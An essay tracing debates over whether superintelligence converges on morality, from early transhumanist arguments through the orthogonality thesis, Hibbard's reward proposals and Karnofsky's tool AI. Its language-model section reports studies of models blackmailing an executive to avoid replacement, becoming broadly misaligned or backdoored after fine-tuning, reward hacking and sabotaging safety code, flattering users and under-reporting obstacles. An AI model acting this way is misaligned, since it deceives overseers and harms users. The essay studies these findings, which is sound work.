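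David Pearce, the philosopher who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, thought that fully understanding other minds would bring concern for them. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he distinguished a narrow calculating machine from a "full-spectrum" superintelligence, which would grasp other beings' experiences from the inside. Some people with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own skin when they see someone else touched, and find it hard to hurt others for that reason. Pearce imagined a mind with that kind of access to every sentient creature, which could no more ignore a stranger's agony than its own. A paperclip maker would lack this knowledge, so Pearce considered it more like a savant than a superintelligence.

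That is a coherent idea of a very good mind, but it does not show that a dangerous machine must have such a mind. To defeat people, a machine has to predict what they will do, and a torturer or a con artist can predict fear without sharing it. If Pearce reserves "superintelligence" for minds that share feelings, people still have to worry about machines that plan brilliantly without sharing them.

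The science writer Michael Chorost applied an idea of the philosopher Peter Singer's to AI. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer compared reasoning to an escalator that carries people further than they meant to go. People start by justifying themselves to their neighbours, but "because it benefits me" persuades nobody, so they look for rules that others could also accept. They then find it hard to explain why the rules should stop at their own tribe, and later their own nation or species. In *Let Artificial Intelligence Evolve*, a 2016 essay in *Slate*, Chorost argued that an AI could not want anything until it had something like feelings, and that people could reward and punish it as soon as it did. He concluded that it would have to develop a moral sense while it was still weak, and that by the time it could cover the Earth with solar panels, it would know that doing so was wrong.

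There is some historical evidence for Singer's escalator. Hall pointed out that human genes have hardly changed in forty thousand years, while people have gone from small tribes more or less constantly at war to societies that keep the peace across a continent. He attributed this mostly to people getting smarter. But the people who became more moral this way all began with human sympathies and lived among others strong enough to demand an explanation for their actions. An AI that learns good behaviour because people can punish it may come to care about them, or it may learn only what they punish, and the difference might not show until they can no longer punish it.

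*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* includes a later, stranger version of the convergence argument, in which the universe contains many superintelligences too far apart to communicate. Each can still model what the others want, and each gains by honouring a bargain they would all accept, so they arrive at a universal morality. People would benefit only if some party to the bargain cared about creatures like them. The same page reports a British poll in which 35% of those who put the chance of AI causing human extinction below 1% said they did not believe AI would want to defeat humanity. They may have had any of these arguments in mind, or may simply have believed that machines do not want anything.

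### How Yudkowsky gave it up

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of posts on Overcoming Bias in September 2008, which later became part of the Sequences. He wrote them years after the events and admitted that he was unsure of the order in which things happened and even of some of the years. The Extropians archive independently confirms his original view.

In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled that his parents played down intelligence and praised experience, and that he reacted by thinking intelligence mattered more than anything. He met the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996 and knew at once that he would spend his life on it. When somebody objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he took this for the usual denial of intelligence's importance. He had built his own ethics by thinking, and nobody could explain the prisoner's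 dilemma to a chimpanzee, so it seemed to follow that superintelligence would bring "supermorality". The chimpanzee example shows that some moral reasoning needs intelligence, but not that intelligence is enough. In *My Best and Worst Mistake*, also from 2008, he blamed this kind of loose reasoning on his refusal to define "intelligence". He had seen AI researchers pick poor definitions and then pursue them, and had gone too far the other way.

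By 1997 he had an argument that he considered formal. Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, recalled that it told him to assume that life has meaning. The reasoning resembles an expected-value calculation. If *p* is the chance that life has meaning, and *V* is the value of a superintelligence that finds the meaning and acts on it, then building one is worth

*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × 0.

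If life is meaningless, nothing matters and the second term is zero, so the plan comes out best however small *p* is. He later traced the flaw to an assumption he had never examined, that whatever is right must persuade every mind.

Bostrom was an early critic of the idea that intelligence brings goodness. In December 1998, on the Extropians list, he called Yudkowsky's argument interesting but unsound, and rejected its premise that nobody knows what the objective morality is. Yudkowsky had conceded that if superintelligences were not bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem". Two days later Yudkowsky (1998) quoted Bostrom's answer that some humans are both very intelligent and very wicked, and that there is no clear reason why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold. The next day, Bostrom (1998) explained that a superintelligence could work out what people mean by "good"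 and "right" and how to apply the words to particular cases. He argued that its makers would still have to build the values in, which Yudkowsky had already called "exactly the wrong answer".

Yudkowsky wanted an AI with no built-in values. In February 1999 he wrote that he could make one that ran without initial goals, and that it was simpler to leave them out. Bostrom replied that a person's fundamental values can change, at puberty for example, but not through a rational choice. In March Yudkowsky responded with the example of a New Age believer who becomes an agnostic, asking if that wasn't a rational choice. This was a weak counterexample, because the agnostic has changed a belief about what exists and may still want the same things as before.

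Bostrom's objection was a good one, but Yudkowsky says a different thought changed his mind. In 2000 it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless, so for them the second term in the calculation was not zero. One of them was presumably Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money for a project that ignored his wish to stay alive. This looked like a minor flaw in a perfect theory. To fix it, Yudkowsky had to ask how a programmer would write a fallback morality into a machine, and for the first time he was working on the problem without assuming that the machine would find the answer by itself.

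Yudkowsky was slow to give up the assumption that intelligence would bring goodness. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he said that in 2001 he still regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". Having that plan let him admit a 10% chance of being wrong, then 20%, without having to stop. He dropped a plan for a huge open-source project to build AI out of self-modifying rules of thumb, but the institute still meant to start programming as soon as it had the money. He later thought he should have stopped and rethought everything he had based on the old assumption.

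His thinking changed while he was trying to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forces a particular outcome to happen. Like a mind or evolution, the effect narrowed the future to a small set of possibilities, though it was neither. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he called anything that does this an "optimization process". He could always imagine a mind that wants things wondering whether its goals were wise, but once he thought of it as a mechanism that models the results of its possible actions and picks whichever scores highest, he could see that any scoring rule would do. He then looked again at his old design and noticed, after six years, that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing, turning everything it could reach into general-purpose tools such as stored energy and computers with no programs to run.

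Some readers doubted that the new picture covered every mind. One of them, Roko, said his own mind did not work like that, and that he had seen no evidence that minds become the optimizers it described when they modify themselves. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not neatly maximize anything, but stood by the insight. Roko had a point, because the mechanism proves that a mind can be intelligent and indifferent, but not that the minds people actually build resemble it. Another commenter remembered the change coming about a year earlier, and being relieved when the institute's long document on Friendly AI appeared in late 2000 or early 2001.

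The last belief Eliezer Yudkowsky gave up was that a well-meaning project would be allowed to succeed. He had told himself that careful researchers would lose to careless ones if they stopped to work on safety. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote that he used to say such things "before I understood that Nature was allowed to kill me". He had realized that following the rules of science and being a nice person gave no protection against a fatal mistake.

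### The orthogonality thesis, premise by premise

The moral-realist account depends on five claims: moral facts exist, a superintelligence would discover them, the discovery would move it to act, this motive would be stronger than its other motives, and what morality demands would turn out well for people. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis need to refute only one of these claims.

Those who argued that superintelligence was dangerous rarely spent much effort on whether moral facts exist, or whether a machine could find them. In 1998, Bostrom had been willing to assume that a superintelligence would understand human morality perfectly. Yudkowsky disputed the idea that understanding must lead to agreement. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), he asked why people are so disturbed by the thought that some possible mind might disagree with them even in principle. He argued that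 because minds are physical systems, for any mind that accepts an argument, somebody could build another that reacts differently. He also argued that a trillion bits can describe about 2 to the power of a trillion possible minds, so a statement about all of them has that many chances to be false.

This refutes the claim that every possible mind would converge. A believer could still make the weaker claim that nearly all the minds anyone is likely to build would converge, and counting possible minds does not settle that.

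Bostrom gave the orthogonality thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He argued that the thesis could hold even if some moral beliefs motivate whoever has them. Anyone who expects intelligence to bring goodness has to rule out three possibilities he raised. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override the moral motive. It might plan superbly but lack some other faculty needed to grasp moral facts fully. Or its design might be so unlike a human mind that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

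The philosopher and mathematician Stuart Armstrong argued in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must believe there is some bad goal for which no civilisation could build an efficient agent, even with enormous resources and a very long time. If a machine could answer any question about how to achieve something, including how to make as many paperclips as possible, a trivial program that carried out its answers would turn it into a paperclip maker of the same intelligence. Someone who denies the thesis must claim that the machine could not answer the paperclip question, although it could answer harder questions about everything else. Tallinn had used the same trivial program to argue against Karnofsky in 2011.

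Armstrong's argument is very strong as a proof that clever, harmful agents are possible, but much weaker as a forecast, because it gives no estimate of how often training will produce such an agent by accident. The argument that superintelligent AI is dangerous depends on such accidents being likely.

The gap between knowing what is right and being moved by it is familiar. Most people can name a charity they ought to support but don't, and a psychopath may pass an ethics exam. Yudkowsky dramatised a deeper gap in his story "Three Worlds Collide", in which humans meet insect-like aliens who eat their own conscious, suffering children. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, stressed that these aliens endorse the practice on reflection and kept it once they had the power to change. Because the story is fiction, it can make this possibility vivid but cannot show that it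 is real. Yudkowsky had also cited a biologist's experiment in which beetles bred for small populations began eating eggs and larvae, but Carlsmith could not find that result in the paper Yudkowsky cited.

Transhumanists paid less attention to the last step of the argument, that a truly moral AI would be good for people, although it may be the weakest. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) pointed out that an AI might value human life only as one case of conscious or intelligent life, which would leave people's chances "at best unclear". Pearce coined the term "utilitronium" for matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible, and observed that classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, seem obliged to convert the universe into it. If classical utilitarianism is correct, a perfectly moral superintelligence would replace humanity with utilitronium.

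### Where the reply depends on Hume

Chalmers traced the dispute to the eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume thought people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but not to determine what they ultimately want, so a perfectly rational being could have any values. Kant thought some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. Chalmers expected that if Kant was right and intelligence goes with rationality, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion" with it.

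Chalmers leaned towards Hume, but said he could not be certain. Discussions of AI tended to assume a machine whose goals were separate from its reasoning. Chalmers doubted that people work this way, that every AI would, or that such a design was even a good route to AI. He also noticed that the Kantian view makes the outcome harder to control, because a machine that can reason its way to better values can also reject the ones its makers gave it.

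Defenders of the orthogonality thesis sometimes included a disputed view about motivation in its definition. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which parts of the risk argument he denied, Yudkowsky's statement of the thesis included the claim that "moral internalism is false". Internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must feel some motivation against it, and philosophers still disagree about whether it is true. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" and found the rest too full of jargon to judge. He is a firm moral realist, so his answer shows that a person can believe in objective moral facts without expecting machines to obey them.

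Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made the strongest version of the Kantian worry in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021). They argued that the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. An AI needs general intelligence to outwit humanity, and in people that includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. But it needs only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to an end, to keep a foolish goal forever. They held that nobody had shown that general intelligence is compatible with every goal, or that instrumental intelligence alone would let a machine escape human control.

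The objection exposes a gap in many short statements of the argument, but it does not make AI safe. Müller and Cannon themselves allowed that a merely instrumental AI could do very great damage. One reply to the objection is that a machine may be able to examine its goal and still find nothing wrong with it, because it can judge the goal only by its own standards. A Kantian would answer that reason supplies a standard of its own, which is a disagreement that Hume and Kant left unresolved. A builder who thinks there is a one in four chance that Kant was right would still need a plan in case he was wrong.

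### What language models have added

Nobody has reported testing convergence on a superintelligence. But people who believed in convergence described a trend, and AI companies have since built a long series of increasingly capable models from human writing, which almost nobody in these debates had expected.

Language models learned a great deal about morality. In *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (2023), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared the moral ratings that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave 464 scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), also by Dillion and colleagues, found that Americans rated ethical advice from a later model, GPT-4o, slightly higher than advice from the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column. The idea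 of a powerful machine that doesn't understand what people value now looks quite dated, though the orthogonality thesis never depended on it.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, so the percentages are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. Still, the result closely matches Bostrom's point that a machine can know what people consider wrong and do it anyway.

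The experiments on emergent misalignment bear most directly on convergence. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on 6,000 new examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples concerned ethics, politics or AI. When the researchers then asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazis as dinner guests, or suggested dangerous doses of medicine to a bored user. On eight selected questions it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the figure was about 6%.

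Two comparisons help explain the result. Models trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The code in the class version was identical to that in the main experiment, but the reply no longer betrayed the person asking. The team also trained a model that behaved badly only when the question contained a trigger phrase, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have missed the bad behavior. When they repeated the main experiment with the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate of bad answers rose to about 50%.

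Other groups found the effect easy to produce and easy to undo. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in models as small as half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity inside an affected model that was also strong when the model read the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made the model's answers worse, and weakening it made them better. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

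A model can also start to behave badly without anyone supplying bad advice. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. It learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to behave badly in other ways. When asked to help with AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much, but the wider bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

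These results count against the claim that intelligence leads a mind towards goodness. The fine-tuned GPT-4o retained nearly all the original's information, including what people think of Nazis, but this didn't stop it from behaving badly. A small amount of training was enough to cause the change, and the stronger model behaved worse than the weaker one. Believers in convergence could still welcome the evidence that good traits are connected. If values were a set of unconnected rules, teaching a model to write unsafe code should have produced only unsafe code. Instead, honesty, kindness and careful programming seem to be linked inside these models, so that damage to one spreads to the rest. Even Yudkowsky called the first result "possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far" for that reason. The same link might let developers strengthen many good traits by training a few.

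AI companies do not assume that a smarter model will behave better. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that this model scored about the same as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. A few models from one company are weak evidence of a trend, but if intelligence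 brought goodness, one would expect steadier improvement than this.

### Which versions survive

The broad claim that any mind becomes good if it becomes intelligent enough has lost most of its appeal as a forecast. A Kantian can still say that today's models are too limited to show what full rationality would do. That may be so, but it leaves people with no protection from machines below that threshold and no way to tell where the threshold is. Pearce can likewise say that experiments on language models prove nothing about minds that feel what others feel, since he doubts that digital computers can have unified conscious experience. The experiments don't refute his view because it has little to do with the machines that companies are building.

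Hall's and Waser's case for cooperation is more convincing, within limits. Many AIs of similar strength would have good reasons to follow rules if they all needed one another and could check one another's promises. Whether those rules would protect people depends on how much power people still had. Chalmers worried that a much stronger AI's laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

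The version of this argument that has held up best is one Hall mentioned almost in passing. He wrote that AIs, unlike people with their animal heritage, "will be constructed entirely of human ideas", and that builders who were wise enough could choose the best ones. Large language models fit the first half of that description well. They start out close to human morality because they are trained on human writing, whatever their intelligence contributes. But that writing also includes the words of villains, and training on 6,000 examples of bad code was enough to bring out similar behavior.

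## AI builders and a donor who accepted some danger but rejected the conclusion

Ben Goertzel, who ran the AGI mailing list, agreed with Yudkowsky that AGI could wipe out humanity, but he was trying to build one anyway. In 2008 the Singularity Institute and Goertzel's company Novamente provided the initial funding for OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, and for a while he held the title of the institute's director of research. In October 2010 he explained his disagreement with his former backers in a blog post, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", which the IEET also published.

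Goertzel used "the Scary Idea" to mean the claim that anyone who makes progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He accepted the much weaker claim that AGI might do so, as he did for nanotechnology and biotechnology. Readers of an earlier post about OpenCog had made the stronger claim to him, saying they hoped his work would fail so that he would not kill everybody. One told him that going ahead without being 100% sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". Others emailed him privately with the same message.

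### Goertzel's four premises

Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and said he had never found the argument clearly set out, so he put together a version himself.

| Premise | Goertzel's verdict |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people | Reasonably plausible, though he was not convinced |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly lose all respect for them | Doubtful. Human values have changed throughout history, take many forms and seem fairly robust |
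| Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely and people will have little hope of stopping it | Possible, but very unlikely before some system has obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and the path to that point will be gradual |
| A hard takeoff from anything but a provably Friendly design will probably produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist | Unknown. The odds depend on features of AGIs that researchers will have to discover by experiment |

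Goertzel agreed that the conclusion followed if you accepted all four premises. His answer on fragile values was the least satisfactory, because it dealt with whether values drift. One LessWrong reader pointed out that the worry was mainly that programmers would fail to get the values into the machine at all. Goertzel partly agreed. He thought people knew their own values mostly through empathy and experience and could not write them down, so an AGI would have to learn them by living among people.

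Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof applies to a mathematical model of a computer, but a real computer obeys physical laws, and physicists keep revising their theories of those laws. Proving that a machine will always pursue a goal also requires stating the goal exactly, and nobody knows how to do that for "safe for people". Goertzel had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its original goals while rewriting itself, but it needed an impractical amount of computing power. He suspected that any AGI running on affordable hardware would be partly unpredictable. So far he has been right, since no company has released a leading AI model with anything like a proof that it is safe. But the lack of a proof is at least as good a reason to hold back as to go ahead.

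Goertzel wanted to start with artificial toddlers, laboratory helpers, video game characters and robot butlers. Researchers would study these systems' thinking and ethical behavior, then develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. He worried much more about nasty people misusing the early systems than about the systems taking off by themselves.

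He also thought that delaying AGI would let people die of diseases it might cure. If his critics could accuse him of a holocaust, he could accuse anyone who held back a beneficial AGI of "killing my grandma". Around 2010 about 55 million people died each year out of nearly seven billion, or 0.8%. Even if AGI would have prevented every one of those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would still have been worthwhile for the people then alive if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. His argument therefore supports hurrying only for people who already think the risk is low, such as one in a thousand. For someone who puts it at one in ten, a few years of useful safety work would be worth the delay.

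### The replies, and a concession

One LessWrong member disliked the post because Goertzel was clever and well read enough not to need every detail spelled out. Another answered that if the institute could not refute him with a single link to a well-organised argument, it should make writing one an urgent priority.

One commenter compared AGI to ordinary software, which nearly always has bugs in its untested parts. The commenter argued that nobody can fully test how a self-improving AGI will behave once it is smarter than its testers, so the part that keeps it from killing people will probably have bugs too. When somebody asked whether the machine could fix its own bugs, the commenter asked who would fix the bugs in its bug-fixing. This does not show that the bugs would be lethal, but it is a better argument than the one about random minds because it applies to builders with good intentions.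 Another reader thought a full proof of safety would be as likely to contain mistakes as the program itself, but still wanted AI researchers, who were taking no precautions in 2010, to take some.

Between January and March 2012, Goertzel debated the institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, in writing. Goertzel recalled a guest lecture that Anna Salamon of the institute had given to his class at Rutgers University in 2010. She told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a mind chosen at random would almost certainly be unfriendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He meant to give his AGI a roughly human design and friendly-looking goals, then raise it in human society. As he remembered it, she then said that there was at least some risk, so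 people should be careful. He had had the same conversation with several others from the institute, and it annoyed him that they asserted near-certainty and then defended only a possibility.

Muehlhauser largely conceded the point, saying that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody there had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to write one for whatever conclusion he still believed after working through the argument.

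They made less progress on goals. Goertzel thought it was stupid to want to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse, and that such a goal was somehow out of harmony with the cosmos. This is close to the idea that intelligent minds converge on goodness. Muehlhauser replied that the goal was stupid only by human standards. Goertzel also argued, more practically, that working everything out from an explicit goal takes a great deal of computation, so a real AGI might run mostly on habits and implicit processes, and its goals might shift with experience. That describes today's language models better than the single-minded maximiser does, but it is not very reassuring, since the goals could shift in any direction.

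### Hibbard and the smiling faces

Goertzel's plan depended on an AGI learning human values from people. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had already argued with Yudkowsky about whether a machine could do that. Hibbard favoured reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. In a 2001 paper he proposed that a superintelligence's basic reward should be human happiness, which it would recognise from people's faces, voices and body language. In a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky used this proposal as an example of technical failure. On 15 June 2006 Hibbard sent a long rebuttal to four mailing lists: SL4, ExI-chat, the AGI list and the World Transhumanist Association's discussion list. It quoted most of what Yudkowsky had written to him.

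In Yudkowsky's example, an AI learns what to value from pictures and later has the power to make whatever it values:

1. The programmers show the AI 15 examples. They label three human smiles as good, and 12 dogs, cats, boats and cars as bad.
2. The AI finds a rule that gets all 15 right. "Smiling people are good" does so, but so does "anything shaped like a smile is good".
3. While the AI is weak, both rules lead to the same behaviour, because it can only produce smiles by pleasing people. The programmers conclude that the training worked.
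4. The AI becomes superintelligent and learns to build things molecule by molecule. It now meets 18 new items, including galaxies, microscopic factories and three tiny smiley faces, and the two rules disagree about the smiley faces.
5. If the AI learned the broader rule, tiny smiley faces are the cheapest good thing it can make, and it fills the galaxy with them.

There are 2^18, or 262,144, ways to sort 18 new items into good and bad, and the 15 labels logically rule out none of them. Something else about the AI has to lead it to the rule its programmers intended.

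Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the example self-contradictory because it assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky answered that the AI could easily tell them apart, but the question was whether it would put them in different categories, since nothing in a picture shows which category its programmers want. He mentioned a well-known story, probably a legend, about an army neural network that was supposed to spot camouflaged tanks but learned to spot cloudy days because of when the photographs were taken. He said a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake with the same photographs.

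Yudkowsky was right about this, but Hibbard had a better reply. He argued that people agree almost unanimously about what is a human being, so an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things as they do. His 2004 version also replaced the fixed recognition of faces with an AI that kept learning from people's approval what happiness was, and was rewarded for producing it. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, since the AI might fill the galaxy with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard had other safeguards, such as counting a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that the AI would gain nothing by killing the miserable. Yudkowsky compared these to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Neither had a finished design. Hibbard did not believe anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, and Yudkowsky could not think of one positive proposal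 in his 2001 design document that he still considered correct.

AI companies later tried something very like Hibbard's second proposal. To train a chatbot, they ask people which of two answers is better, train another model to predict those choices, and use its predictions as the reward. This method made language models useful to the public, but it also produced milder versions of the chirping speakers. In *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to learn from human judgements how to grasp an object, but instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and encourage bad ideas. The company said in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that one cause was a new reward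 based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In both cases people noticed and fixed the problem, as Hibbard would have expected, but they could do so because the systems were weak.

### Loosemore: a clever AI would know what we meant

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who taught at Wells College in New York State, thought Hibbard's charge of self-contradiction was correct and applied to many other disaster stories. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) is named after one of these stories, in which an AI ordered to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward. The institute's introduction to the subject had a version in which people sit happily in jars. Loosemore remarked that most of us would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously suggested this, yet the institute called the machine that suggested it superintelligent.

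Loosemore argued that a machine that clever would know its own reasoning could go wrong, because its concepts are vague at the edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short when it runs out of time. If its programmers told it that the dopamine plan was such an error, it could go ahead only by treating its conclusion as beyond question, which he called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". An AI that knew it was fallible but acted as if it were infallible would have a contradiction at its core, and he did not believe such a machine could ever outwit humanity.

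In the LessWrong discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a defender of Yudkowsky replied that the AI would not need to think itself infallible. It would understand its programmers' protests and know that they now regarded its goal as a mistake, but it would carry on because nobody had programmed it to want what they wanted. Similarly, natural selection gave people a desire for sex because sex produces children, but learning this does not make them feel obliged to give up contraception.

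The obvious next step is to program the AI to do what its makers mean. Yudkowsky thought checking with the programmers was an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI whose goal was to satisfy them might rewire their brains until they were satisfied. Loosemore asked why an AI instructed to check first would rewire their brains before checking. His objection to the example is fair, but the builders would still need to make the AI care about checking honestly. They would have to do this while it was too simple to understand what "honestly" meant, because its goals would already be in place by the time it fully understood.

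Loosemore lost the argument about logic, but his claim about engineering held up better. He thought the disaster stories assumed a machine that reasons in explicit statements and maximises one written goal. Nobody had come close to building a general intelligence of that kind. The alternative was a system in which huge numbers of simple units adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, so that no single faulty line decides everything. He cited the world's roughly seven billion people as working examples. Companies did eventually get general abilities out of neural networks, which are much closer to his alternative and very good at taking account of context. But some people have been tyrants, so a design like this does not guarantee safety. Loosemore also predicted that even a badly designed logical AI would notice its contradiction and rebuild itself to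 be safe, but it would do so only if safety were already one of its goals.

### Karnofsky and tool AI

Donors kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute. In May 2012, Karnofsky responded with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which advised them not to give. He posted it only on LessWrong, where he expected to find everyone who would care.

Karnofsky used the institute's own reasoning against it. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the institute built what it believed to be a Friendly AI and 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked a formal argument for its safety. By the institute's account, a small error would be fatal, and nobody would have tested the theory before the world's survival depended on it. Cryptographers have been proving schemes secure for decades and still discover that some of their proofs were wrong or proved the wrong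 thing.

He thought there was a safer way to build AGI, and that programmers were already using it. Google Maps compares possible routes, scores them and shows you the best one. If you don't like it, you can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick you. An agent and a tool both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given their data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. As long as programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave out the execution. A tool AGI might also help them work out how to build a safe agent.

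Karnofsky answered several objections to this. He said a tool that needed more data could prompt its users for it, and a tool could improve itself for a fixed number of rounds and then stop. Rival teams that released agents in a race for power would already be ignoring ordinary caution and would probably not apply a theory of Friendliness, so the world would need security measures against them. This last answer was a good reason not to fund the theory, but in giving it Karnofsky was also admitting that people might build agents no matter how safe tools were.

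He also suspected that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly AI would turn out to be irrelevant. Programmers judged Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, and Siri, Apple's assistant, by how helpful it was. If "intelligent" in practice meant "does what we want", friendliness might come with successful engineering.

The institute did not impress Karnofsky. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. He also thought that an organisation with such an important argument should have won over more experts. In the exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn had offered him the example of Moshe Looks, who worked on AGI at Google. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, however annoying it was to admit he was right. A year later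 Karnofsky still found the endorsements thin. Muehlhauser read a draft of the critique and agreed that its complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had never answered clearly in writing.

Yudkowsky answered the part about tools. He wrote that an AI that "just shows you a plan" is simple only when described in English. It has to work out what you want, predict the effects of actions, search among far more plans than it can examine, and explain its choice, and nobody knew how to program any of these safely. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, you could not check the claim by reading the sequence. He also borrowed a reader's example of an AI that chooses its words for their effect. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI replies that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid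 of the disease at no cost.

Karnofsky could fairly have said that this AI is an agent whose only actions are words. But the example shows how easily a tool could become an agent, since somebody has to decide what makes a good explanation. Yudkowsky's remarks about existing software were more damaging to Karnofsky's argument. Most software acts without human approval because waiting for approval is slow. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's permission, and a trading program places orders in microseconds without a person approving each one.

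### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from sceptic to advocate. He gave the full story in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has experts, and that the experts on AI must have strong reasons for ignoring the institute, even if they had never published them. He guessed that one of those reasons was the difference between tools and agents.

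In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met people who worked on machine learning. Most of their colleagues took no interest in the dangers of AI, or kept quiet for fear of looking unserious, and did not seem to have definite reasons for dismissing them. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and its reception in 2014 astonished him. Stuart Russell agreed that the problem was real, and none of the researchers Karnofsky came across defended themselves with the idea of tool AI. Reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the danger than Bostrom and the institute's staff.

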